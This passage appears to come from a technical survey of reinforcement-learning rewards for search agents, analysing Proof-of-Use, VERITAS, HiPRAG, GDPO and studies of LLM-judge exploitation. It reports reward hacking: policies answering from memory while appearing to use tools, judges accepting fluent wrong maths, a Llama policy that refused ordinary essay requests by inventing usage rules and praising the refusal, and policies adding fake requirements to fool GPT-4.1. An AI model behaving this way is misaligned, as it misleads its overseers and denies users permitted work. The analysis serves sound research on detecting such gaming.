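Ma and colleagues' remedy, Proof-of-Use, gives the policy four tools: web search, a web browser, a search of local documents, and a knowledge graph (a database of facts about how things are related). The software numbers every item a tool returns. Before the policy reasons about the results, it must write "yes" or "no" to say whether they were helpful, and after a "yes" it must cite the numbers of the useful items.

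A program first checks whether this declaration is valid. The step earns 1 if the tags are well formed, a "yes" comes with citations, a "no" comes without any, and every cited number exists. Otherwise it earns −1. The rollout's citation reward is the average over its steps. The program checks only the declaration's form, so a policy that wrote "no" after every search would earn the maximum reward.

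The perturbation reward measures how much the verdict depends on the cited evidence. Suppose the policy reads the Spears biography and assigns a probability of 0.9 to "yes". The software replaces the cited text with text on an unrelated topic and recalculates the probability. If it falls to 0.3, the reward is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If it stays at 0.9, the reward is zero.

After a "no" verdict, the test instead measures how much a passage that looks relevant to the query raises the probability of "yes". A language model writes the passage, which may not be accurate, and the software substitutes it for one of the returned items. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the reward is 0.4. To limit computation, Ma and colleagues test one step per rollout, chosen at random from those that passed the validity check.

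The test doesn't cover everything in the paper's definition of tool-call hacking, because it checks whether the verdict changes, not whether the reasoning or the answer does. A policy could learn to recognise passages on the right topic, give accurate verdicts and still answer from memory. Because the replacement text is unrelated to the question, the test also can't show whether the policy reads the details. A biography altered to give a different birthplace would be a harder test, since a policy that relied on the passage would have to change its answer.

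The third component is the answer-support score. GPT-4o-mini compares the final answer with the cited evidence, using the Faithfulness metric from the Ragas evaluation toolkit. The score is zero if the policy never searched or never produced a valid citation. Training blends this score with one from an LLM judge that compares the answer with the reference answer, and the reference-based score gets more weight as the policy improves. The overall reward is the average of the citation reward, the perturbation reward and this blended answer score.

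### Results against DeepResearcher

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. The main comparison is with DeepResearcher, which had web search and a browser. They also trained DeepResearcher+, a version with the same tools as Proof-of-Use but rewards only for format and correctness. The figures are the percentages of answers that an LLM judge accepted.

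| Question set | DeepResearcher | DeepResearcher+ | Proof-of-Use, demonstrations only | Proof-of-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 64.3 | 61.7 | 45.5 | 67.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 66.6 | 67.4 | 41.9 | 78.0 |
| Natural Questions | 61.9 | 58.7 | 56.0 | 67.2 |
| TriviaQA | 85.0 | 82.1 | 60.6 | 89.6 |
| MuSiQue | 29.3 | 26.5 | 12.4 | 34.1 |
| Bamboogle | 72.8 | 70.4 | 35.2 | 74.6 |
| PopQA | 52.7 | 54.5 | 41.4 | 61.2 |

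Proof-of-Use scored highest on every set. It beat DeepResearcher by 11.4 points on 2WikiMultihopQA but by only 2.9 on HotpotQA. Except on Bamboogle, each score comes from a sample of 512 questions, so a three-point gap could easily be chance. The DeepResearcher scores on six of the sets are identical to those in Dai and colleagues' WebFilter paper, so they probably come from an earlier publication, which may have sampled different questions.

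DeepResearcher+ is the fairer comparison because Ma and colleagues trained it themselves with the same tools. Proof-of-Use beat it by an average of 7.2 points in judged accuracy and 4.6 points in F1. The gain may be larger in judged accuracy because the Proof-of-Use reward included an LLM judge's assessment of correctness. The paper claims gains in both measures on all the datasets outside the training data, but the original DeepResearcher had a higher F1 on TriviaQA and Bamboogle.

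Before reinforcement learning, Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned the Proof-of-Use policy on research sessions generated by GPT-5, keeping those that had three to ten steps and followed the citation rules. The paper mentions no such fine-tuning for DeepResearcher+. As the table shows, fine-tuning alone produced a weak agent, so imitation by itself can't account for the final scores, but it may have prepared the policy to benefit from reinforcement learning. The paper doesn't include a version that was fine-tuned on these sessions and then rewarded only for correct answers, which would separate the effect of the fine-tuning from that of the evidence rewards.

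The ablations give some evidence that the individual rewards help. Training was more stable and ended at a higher level when the perturbation test covered two steps per rollout. Without the answer-support score, training often collapsed in its later stages. All of these versions kept the comparison with the reference answer. The citation, perturbation and answer-support rewards could be computed without a reference answer, so they might suit open-ended questions, but Ma and colleagues never trained a policy on those three alone.

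### Adding an irrelevant tool

Ma and colleagues also tested the agents on two sets of biomedical questions, with a medical search tool that the agents had not used in training. They then added another tool that was deliberately useless for the task.

| Question set | DeepResearcher | With the useless tool | Proof-of-Use | With the useless tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 38.9 | 31.8 | 45.6 | 43.9 |
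| PQArefEval | 42.1 | 37.6 | 48.7 | 48.3 |

On BioASQ, adding the useless tool lowered DeepResearcher's score by 7.1 points and Proof-of-Use's by 1.7. This is good evidence that a useless tool affects Proof-of-Use less, but the rewards may not be the cause. Proof-of-Use trained with four tools and DeepResearcher with two, so Proof-of-Use had more practice at choosing between tools. DeepResearcher+ had the same practice as Proof-of-Use, but the paper reports its scores only without the useless tool (37.1 on BioASQ and 42.4 on PQArefEval).

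### What tool-use entropy measures

The paper's main evidence that DeepResearcher was tool-call hacking is a chart of entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its calls over its tools. If p_i is the share of calls that go to tool i, and there are K tools, the normalised entropy is

H = −Σ p_i log p_i / log K

The normalized entropy of an agent's tool use equals 1 when the agent uses every tool equally and 0 when it uses only one. DeepResearcher's entropy fell during training, while Proof-of-Use's settled at an intermediate level. In a later count, DeepResearcher+ made 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the browser. If the remaining calls were split evenly between the other two tools, its entropy would be about 0.19.

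Low entropy shows that an agent favours one tool, not that it ignores the results. An agent could send every query to web search and base its answer on what it found, and its entropy would be 0 without any hacking. An agent that used four tools equally but ignored everything they returned would have an entropy of 1. The measure is undefined for Search-R1, which has only one tool, because log K is zero.

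Using one tool almost exclusively may still be a fault. An agent that rarely opens the pages its searches find is probably missing information. But the chart can't show whether the agent's answers depend on the evidence it retrieves.

Ma and colleagues do report one direct test. They replaced the text of a search result with the single word "content", keeping the result's structure. DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and continued. The Proof-of-Use policy marked the result unhelpful and decided to try another tool. Ma and colleagues describe this contrast as consistent across questions but give no rates. The test also closely resembles Proof-of-Use's training, which rewarded the policy for lowering its verdict when the software removed the evidence.

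### Changing the evidence and observing the response

Experiments that change only what a tool returns give more direct evidence of dependence. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) did this with three agents that use tools to carry out tasks rather than answer questions. When one decisive record was unavailable, the rate at which the agents acted fell by 37 to 45 percentage points, but they still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of cases. In 65 of the 66 cases where they acted without the record, they called the tool that should have supplied it, though possibly only after acting. Contradictory records reduced action by 55 to 70 points in the cases where that test was possible.

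Researchers have designed similar tests for search agents. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) intervenes on the documents that each search returns to an agent that answers questions from Wikipedia. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) compares 10,000 pairs of search states that have the same history, reasoning and query, but the policy has the newly retrieved passages in only one state of each pair. The difference in the accuracy of the policy's conclusions measures what the passages contributed. IG-Search's information gain uses the same logic during training, but measures the probability of the reference answer.

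For the perfume question, a developer could run the trained policy once with the real biography and once with a copy that gives a different birthplace. Repeating this test across many questions and counting how often the answer changes would measure tool-call hacking much better than entropy does. An unchanged answer would not always indicate hacking, because a policy that rejects a false passage after checking other sources is behaving well.

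### Three kinds of faithfulness in Search-R1 and ReSearch

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, a study from Amazon Web Services, examined what search agents write between searches. They define three kinds of faithfulness:

- Think-search: the query follows from the reasoning before it. A policy that reasons that it needs Spears's birthplace should then search for that.
- Information-think: the reasoning after a search makes use of what the search returned.
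- Think-answer: the final reasoning supports the answer. In their test for short answers, the answer's text must appear in that reasoning.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the first two. The team applied all three to published 7-billion-parameter models, including Search-R1 and ReSearch, a similar agent also trained on outcome rewards. These are the results on HotpotQA.

| Model | Exact match | Think-search | Information-think | Think-answer |
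|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.433 | 0.817 | 0.564 | 0.774 |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 0.436 | 0.827 | 0.236 | 0.122 |
| ReSearch | 0.406 | 0.808 | 0.586 | 0.912 |
| DeSA | 0.424 | 0.256 | 0.160 | 0.485 |

Search-R1 and ReSearch usually searched for what they had reasoned they needed, but used the results in their reasoning only a little more than half the time. On Natural Questions, both scored about 0.7 on information-think faithfulness, which measures whether a model's reasoning uses the results it retrieves. The models' accuracy hardly varied with faithfulness. A version of Search-R1 with an added format reward answered as many HotpotQA questions correctly as the original, but its information-think faithfulness was less than half as high.

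The scores measure whether the written reasoning mentions the evidence, so a model with a low score may still have used the passages. When Xu and colleagues read the rollouts of the version with the format reward, they found that it often wrote no reasoning about the results. In one case, it wrote that it needed to find out who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics and then correctly answered Wilhelm Röntgen. It may have remembered the name or read it in the retrieved text without commenting on it. To find out whether the answer relied on the evidence, one would have to change the evidence and see whether the answer changed.

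The judge is also told to check only whether the reasoning "considers" the retrieved information, which is a looser test than the definition. In one of the paper's examples, the question was about the title of Louisa Goldman's husband, and the search returned a passage naming Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as the parents of the banker Walter Sachs. Search-R1 discussed the passage, concluded that it contained nothing about her husband and repeated the same search. The paper classes this as unfaithful, but a judge could reasonably decide that the model had considered the passage.

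### Rewarding faithful reasoning

Xu and colleagues then retrained Search-R1 with small rewards for faithfulness, a method they call VERITAS. A correct answer earns 1, information-think faithfulness adds at most 0.05, and think-answer faithfulness adds at most 0.02. They gave no reward for think-search faithfulness because it was already high. Claude was too slow and expensive to use in training, so they fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 24,000 of Claude's information-think judgments. On 100 examples labelled by one of the researchers, this smaller judge had a kappa of 0.82.

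The best version used only the information-think reward. The table compares it with Search-R1.

| Question set | Exact match, Search-R1 | Exact match, VERITAS | Information-think, Search-R1 | Information-think, VERITAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.482 | 0.486 | 0.762 | 0.933 |
| TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.650 | 0.745 | 0.821 |
| PopQA | 0.450 | 0.463 | 0.695 | 0.819 |
| HotpotQA | 0.437 | 0.445 | 0.614 | 0.718 |
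| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.381 | 0.423 | 0.349 | 0.354 |
| MuSiQue | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.442 | 0.490 |
| Bamboogle | 0.425 | 0.456 | 0.651 | 0.744 |
| Average | 0.431 | 0.447 | 0.608 | 0.697 |

Think-answer faithfulness also rose, from 0.808 to 0.869, although it was not directly rewarded. Adding a reward for it made little difference; faithfulness was 0.870 and average exact match was 0.445.

The gain in accuracy is small but probably not due to chance in one training run. Three more runs had average accuracies of 0.442, 0.446 and 0.445, although the comparison uses only one published Search-R1 model. It is less clear that better faithfulness caused the gain, although Xu and colleagues conclude that it did. Accuracy rose most, by 4.2 points, on 2WikiMultihopQA, where information-think faithfulness hardly changed. On Natural Questions, faithfulness rose by 17 points but accuracy rose by less than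 half a point.

The timing of the faithfulness reward also mattered. In the reported version, Xu and colleagues rewarded only correct answers for the first epoch (one pass through the training data), then phased in the faithfulness reward. When the faithfulness reward applied from the start, information-think faithfulness reached 0.766, but average exact match was only 0.433. They interpret this as reward hacking, because the policy explored less and focused too much on the faithfulness score. Giving the faithfulness reward a weight above 0.05 also reduced accuracy.

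The faithfulness gains need an independent check. According to the paper, the fine-tuned judge that supplied the training reward also scored the trained models, so some of the rise from 0.608 to 0.697 may reflect that judge's biases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had assessed the original agents, could rescore the trained models.

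## Combining several rewards into one number

GRPO needs a single reward for each rollout, but most systems compute several: an answer score, perhaps a score for retrieval or citations, a format check and a bonus for searching. Developers can add these with fixed weights, make one conditional on another, or change the weights during training. Whichever they choose, GRPO's normalisation can give a small bonus far more influence than its weight suggests.

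### Fixed weights in DeepRubric

Zhu and colleagues add four scores, each between 0 and 1:

R = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × search

The search score is the number of tool calls divided by six, capped at 1. Half of the format score depends on the answer tags, and the rest on whether the rollout contains citations, reasoning and at least one tool call. An LLM judge determines 60% of the citation score by checking each claim against its sources. The other 40% depends on structure, such as how evenly the report spreads its citations and whether it cites six different sources.

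A program can therefore compute 0.38 of the total reward without assessing the report's content. A well-formatted report with accurate citations and six tool calls would get a reward of 0.5 even if it met none of the rubric's criteria. Going from no tool calls to six adds 0.12 (0.10 for searching and 0.02 for format), as much as raising the rubric score by 0.24. The team's ablations varied the rubrics but kept these weights, so they don't show whether other weights would work better.

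A score's influence also depends on how much it varies within a group. Once all eight reports have the right format, their format scores are identical and have no effect. Suppose half the reports make three tool calls and get a search score of 0.5, while the other half make six and get 1. The standard deviation of the search scores is then 0.25. If the standard deviation of the rubric scores is only 0.05, the search and rubric scores each contribute a spread of 0.025 to the reward, even though the rubric has five times the weight.

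### A gated bonus for good search decisions

A gate gives one reward only if another reaches a threshold. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, use a gate to train agents to search only when necessary. They warn that simply penalising searches can teach a policy not to search even when it lacks the information. HiPRAG instead adds a bonus for good decisions, but only if the final answer and the format are both right. With A and F equal to 1 for a right answer and right format and 0 otherwise, the reward is

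R = 0.8 × A + 0.2 × F + λ × A × F × (good steps / all steps)

The main experiments set λ to 0.4.

| Answer | Format | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 + 0.4 × share of good steps |
| Right | Wrong | 0.8 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

The format divides the reasoning into steps, and in each step the policy answers one sub-question by searching or from memory. To detect a needless search, the software asks the policy the search query as a question, without search results. GPT-4.1 mini compares the reply with the conclusion that the policy reached after searching. If they match, the search counts as needless. To detect a missing search, GPT-5 mini checks the facts and logic of each step that relied on memory. If it finds an error, the step counts as a missing search.

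In the perfume example, the third search looked up where McComb is. If the policy could have answered that from memory, two of its three steps are good and the reward is 1 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 1.27. Leaving out the third search would raise it to 1.4.

Neither detector needs a reference answer, but both can mislabel steps. The first compares two of the policy's own answers, so it treats a sensible check of something the policy half remembers as a needless search. The second would count a mistake in comparing two dates as a missing search, although searching might not have prevented it. A policy could also increase its share of good steps by adding true but obvious statements. Adding two such statements to one needless search and one good step would raise the reward from 1.2 to 1.3.

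### What the gate achieved

Wu and colleagues compared HiPRAG with the same training at λ = 0. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. The table gives average percentages over seven question sets, first without the bonus and then with it. It shows needless searches as a share of search steps, and missing searches as a share of the steps that relied on memory.

| Policy and algorithm | Correct answers | Needless searches | Missing searches |
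|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, PPO | 59.3 → 64.1 | 6.1 → 4.9 | 47.5 → 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GRPO | 58.5 → 64.4 | 8.4 → 4.1 | 52.1 → 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, PPO | 53.3 → 64.5 | 7.6 → 6.2 | 33.9 → 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 61.2 → 67.2 | 5.2 → 2.3 | 43.3 → 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B base, PPO | 60.3 → 65.4 | 3.8 → 3.2 | 44.0 → 41.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, PPO | 56.4 → 64.8 | 7.3 → 6.0 | 57.6 → 49.7 |

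Accuracy rose in all six comparisons, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. The largest gain, 11.2 points, partly reflects a weak baseline, because the 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO did worse without the bonus than the 3-billion-parameter one. Needless searches fell from 5.2% in the team's own baseline to 2.3%. The models that supplied the training bonus also measured these rates, which may exaggerate the improvement. The paper's headline claim is a larger fall, from over 27% to 2.3%, but it takes the starting figure from earlier work.

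Most of the accuracy gain seems to come from checking facts rather than from discouraging searches. When the 3-billion-parameter Instruct model was trained with PPO, a bonus based only on missing searches gave 63.3% accuracy. A bonus based only on needless searches gave 58.8%, slightly below the baseline, and the rate of missing searches rose to 52.7%. Part of the benefit may come from GPT-5 mini's knowledge, which probably far exceeds the policy's.

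Accuracy also depended on λ. It was 59.6% at λ = 0.2, 64.1% at 0.4 and 62.5% at 0.6. Wu and colleagues argue that a large bonus encourages short, cautious plans over steps that might correct an error. This test used PPO. Under GRPO, λ has no effect in a group where every rollout has the right answer and format, because the normalisation cancels it. If all the steps are good in one of five such rollouts and half are good in each of the others, the advantages are 2 and −0.5 for any positive λ, so training would discourage four correct rollouts.

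### A schedule that follows accuracy

In the answer score of Proof-of-Use, Ma and colleagues shift the weight from evidence support to correctness as the policy improves. At training step s, they average correctness over the batch to get ĉ_s and update a moving average:

c̄_s = β × c̄_(s−1) + (1 − β) × ĉ_s

A logistic function converts this average into the weight on evidence support:

α_s = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(τ − c̄_s)))

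answer score = α_s × support + (1 − α_s) × correctness

Here β controls how slowly the average changes, τ is the accuracy at which the two scores have equal weight, and κ controls how sharply the weight shifts. The table uses κ = 10 and τ = 0.5 as an illustration.

| Average accuracy | Weight on support (α) | Score for a supported but wrong answer | Score for an unsupported but correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
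| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Early in training, the weight on support is high, so a policy that answers faithfully from a bad source receives much more reward than one that guesses correctly. Ma and colleagues accept this because correct answers are too rare at first to guide learning. The weight depends on accuracy rather than the number of training steps, so it rises again if accuracy falls. A rollout with an invalid format receives a total reward of −1 regardless of the weight.

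When the team replaced the schedule with a fixed average of the two scores, training progressed more slowly at first and levelled off lower. This supports using the schedule, but the evidence is only a comparison of training curves.

The whole batch shares one value of α, although some questions are much harder than others. Late in training, every rollout in a group may still score zero for correctness on a hard question, and then only support can make their answer scores differ. If the citation and perturbation rewards are also equal across the group, GRPO's normalization scales the differences in support back to full strength, however small α has become.

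### How a bonus of 0.1 can count as much as a right answer

In WebFilter, Dai and colleagues give a malformed response −1. Otherwise, the rollout earns the main reward, which combines F1 with the judge's two verdicts. If the main reward is zero, the rollout earns 0.1 if it used a search operator and 0 otherwise. They intend this bonus to encourage early exploration and to matter less as the policy starts answering correctly.

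Suppose four rollouts all fail and only the first used an operator, so the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.0433. The first rollout's advantage is 0.075 / 0.0433 = 1.73, and the others get −0.58. If the first rollout had instead earned 1 for a perfect answer, the mean and standard deviation would both be ten times larger. Its advantage would still be 1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between 0.1 and 1.

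WebFilter draws 16 rollouts per question, which makes the effect stronger. If all 16 answers are wrong and only one rollout uses a search operator, that rollout gets an advantage of √15 ≈ 3.87, the same as a single perfect answer among 15 complete failures. That advantage applies to every token the policy wrote, so the update also reinforces the wrong answer.

The bonus matters much less when another rollout succeeds. With rewards of 1, 0.1, 0 and 0, the advantages are 1.72, −0.42, −0.65 and −0.65, so training still discourages the failed rollout that used an operator. The bonus therefore has more influence when whole groups often fail, as they do early in training.

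This may explain why such a small bonus made the policy use operators much more often. The bonus did no obvious harm to WebFilter's accuracy, but GRPO would have reinforced a useless behavior just as strongly.

The rule can also score an answer that shares no words with the reference above one that partly matches it. An answer with no shared words earns 0.1 if the policy used an operator, while an answer with an F1 of 0.2 earns 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 if the judge rejects both the answer and the use of operators.

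### Keeping a small bonus small

One remedy is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. According to Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2 do this, mainly to avoid a bias related to question difficulty. Another is to normalise each reward separately and apply the weights afterwards, as GDPO does. For rewards r_k with weights w_k, the advantage of rollout i is

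A_i = Σ w_k × (r_k,i − mean(r_k)) / std(r_k)

GDPO then normalises these values across the whole batch. Developers can also give the bonus only when the answer is right. The table applies each method to a reward of 1 for a right answer plus 0.1 for an operator. It shows the advantage of the one rollout that differs from the other three, before GDPO's batch normalisation.

| Method | All wrong, one uses an operator | One right, no operators | All right, one uses an operator |
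|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the total | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| No division by the standard deviation | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| Separate normalisation, weights 1 and 0.1 | 0.17 | 1.73 | 0.17 |
| Gate, then GRPO | 0 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

A gate stops the bonus from rewarding failures, but the bonus can still dominate when every answer is right. The gate also removes the early encouragement that WebFilter's rule provides. EviBack instead shrinks the advantages of groups with no verified success.

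Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation worked badly when Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. Over five runs, the model produced the right format 76.3% of the time with GRPO, 80.7% with GDPO and 0% with GRPO without the division. The team attributes the failure to instability. Another possible reason is that the model needed the division to learn the format, because dividing amplifies differences in format when correctness is tied.

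### Separate normalisation and gates in practice

*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests GDPO on a search agent called MultiSearch. The agent earns the F1 score of its answer, 0.1 if it averages more than two queries per search step, and 0.1 if its notes contain the reference answer. It receives these 0.1 bonuses only when F1 is above zero. The table shows exact-match scores averaged over seven question sets.

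| Policy | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, base | 0.403 | 0.422 |
| 3 billion parameters, Instruct | 0.384 | 0.416 |
| 7 billion parameters, base | 0.403 | 0.445 |
| 7 billion parameters, Instruct | 0.400 | 0.422 |

With GRPO, the policy quickly learned to write several queries, while its answers and notes improved more slowly. Liu, Mao and colleagues conclude that the easiest reward dominated the total. Their main claim also depends on the algorithm, since the 7-billion-parameter base model beats AutoRefine's score of 0.434 with GDPO but falls well short of it with GRPO.

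Normalising each reward separately cancels its scale, so the 0.1 in MultiSearch's bonuses doesn't limit them; only the weights applied after normalisation do. If a score varies only because of noise in the judge, separate normalisation scales up that noise as if it were a real difference between answers. If every answer in a batch were wrong, GDPO's final batch step would restore the bonus to full strength.

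The gate in MultiSearch is also loose, since an answer passes if it shares one word with the correct answer. For example, "Jackson, Mississippi" would pass as an answer to the perfume question.

Gating a reward, or giving it only when a condition is met, can work when lowering its weight does not. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with one reward for a right answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit. They then gave the length reward only when the answer was also right. The table shows the results on AIME, a mathematics competition.

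| Training | Right answers | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, no gate | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, no gate | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO with gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO with gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only GDPO with the gate improved on the untrained model's accuracy. The gate helped much less on the other four mathematics sets, where its effect with GDPO ranged from −0.4 to 1.9 points.

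Some requirements should not be traded off against other rewards. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) gives an example from training agents to act as caregivers, with safety as one of GDPO's five rewards. A rollout that violates safety but scores 8 for reaching its goal could have a higher advantage than a safe rollout that scores 5. Similarly, a high rubric score could make up for an invented source in a report. A gate that withholds the rubric reward from any report with an invented source would prevent this.

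Gates are harder to use on open-ended questions because there is no reference answer to show which rollouts succeeded. A developer could require a minimum rubric score instead, but a policy that learned to get undeservedly high scores from the judge would then receive the gated bonuses too.

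## How trained models exploit LLM judges

Early in training, a judge's score and the true quality of a policy's answers usually rise together. With more training, the score can keep rising while quality levels off or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. This happens because the score reflects both the quality of an answer and the judge's errors. An untrained policy has many real faults, and correcting them earns reward. Once it has corrected most of them, more of the remaining reward comes from answers that the judge overrates.

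### Where the two scores part

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring its answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded Qwen's answers to HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of medical questions. Both graders' scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, Claude's score had fallen while GPT-4o-mini's had climbed to 72%, and the gap between them had widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, Claude's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

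A constant bias in either judge could not produce this pattern, because it would shift the whole curve without making it fall. Claude's errors might have changed as the answers changed, and the comparison had no human graders to rule that out. But the policy's answers also collapsed into repetitive templates late in training, which suggests the policy was exploiting the judge.

Mathematics problems avoid this doubt because a program can check the answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on school mathematics. The judges saw each problem and solution but no reference answer. The table shows results on held-out problems before training and after 150 steps.

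| Policy | Judge | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-3B | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
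| 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-7B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |

The judges accepted fluent solutions that contained mistakes. For example, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution in which every step was right until the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. When a program checked the answers instead, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the training method could improve that policy. The smaller policy did not clearly improve with either reward.

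These runs also show that a judge's error rate can change as the policy trains. Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct solutions before training. At that threshold, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong solutions at first and 47% late in training. For the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the rate rose from 45% to 99%.

### What a search policy can choose

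Unlike a policy that only writes answers, a search policy issues queries that determine which documents the judge reads. It can therefore increase its reward by finding pages that the judge overrates as well as by finding better ones.

The judge's approvals, which earn the reward, also tend to be less reliable than its rejections. In the test by Alaofi and colleagues, GPT-4 with a basic prompt was right 56% of the time when it called a passage relevant and 92% of the time when it called one irrelevant.

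The policy has even more control over a final report, because it selects the sources and writes the claims. It can cite whichever source agrees with a claim, or search, ignore the results and answer from memory, which is tool-call hacking. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately tuned a RAG system to an LLM judge to see how much this could raise its scores. The system scored near-perfectly when parts of the evaluation, such as the judge's prompt or the list of facts that a good report should contain, were leaked or predictable. A policy in training doesn't see the judge's prompt, but it can learn what the judge accepts from thousands of rewards.

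Models can also exploit step rewards. *PiCA* rewards each search by how much it raises the logarithm of a trained model's estimate of the chance of success. The rewards add up to the total rise in this logarithm, and a search that leaves the estimate unchanged earns nothing. But the estimate can be wrong, and an extra search can raise it without bringing the answer any closer. *PiCA* cites the risk of reward hacking and subtracts a penalty starting at the third step.

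The policies trained by Wang, by Yang and colleagues, and in the experiments below all answered without searching, so applying these results to search agents is an inference.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons in writing before scoring might be harder to fool. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on general instructions, such as requests for essays. They used gpt-oss-120b, a strong open-weight model, as the gold-standard judge, so an answer counted as good if that model scored it highly.

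First, gpt-oss-120b scored about 164,000 examples on a scale from 0 to 9. The team used these scores to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score immediately. The reasoning judges learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and scores, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to those of gpt-oss-120b.

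The team then trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. The reward came only from the small judge. Both the small judge and gpt-oss-120b scored the policies on 1,000 held-out instructions.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking, whatever the judge's size. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later. Penalizing drift from the original model didn't prevent reward hacking at any of the four penalty weights tested.

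Judged only by the scores from gpt-oss-120b, training with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters appeared to work. The scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

The answers had not improved, however. The researchers read over 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it consistently refused the request, invented a usage rule that prohibited it, and added a note praising the refusal. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, the policy declined, and the gold-standard judge accepted the invented rule and gave the refusal a 9. The judge's instructions already said to treat answers crafted to win high scores as very poor, and adding rules against this trick didn't help.

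The policy had therefore learned to get high scores from the gold-standard judge as well as from its own. It also exploited GPT-4.1, the judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. It added requirements that its own answer met to the user's request, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as genuine. All these scores include the benchmark's adjustment for style, so the adjustment did not prevent the exploit. The policies based on Qwen models did not score as high.

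Liu, Yu and colleagues also varied how they trained the judges. The table shows each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b (100 is perfect) and what happened to the policies trained with that judge.

| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Similar reward hacking |
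| 4B, imitated reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, imitated reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8B, imitated short reasoning (43 tokens on average) | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking than with medium-length reasoning |
| 8B, imitated medium-length reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but below the judges with long reasoning |

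A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b poorly predicted the scores of policies trained with it. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge did, yet policies trained with it scored far higher. The team concludes that access to the gold-standard judge's reasoning is essential. The result could also arise because a judge trained to imitate another model's reasoning may learn to make the same mistakes, so that both overrate the same answers. If so, the model a judge learned from is a poor independent evaluator of policies trained with that judge.

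### Empty and formulaic answers

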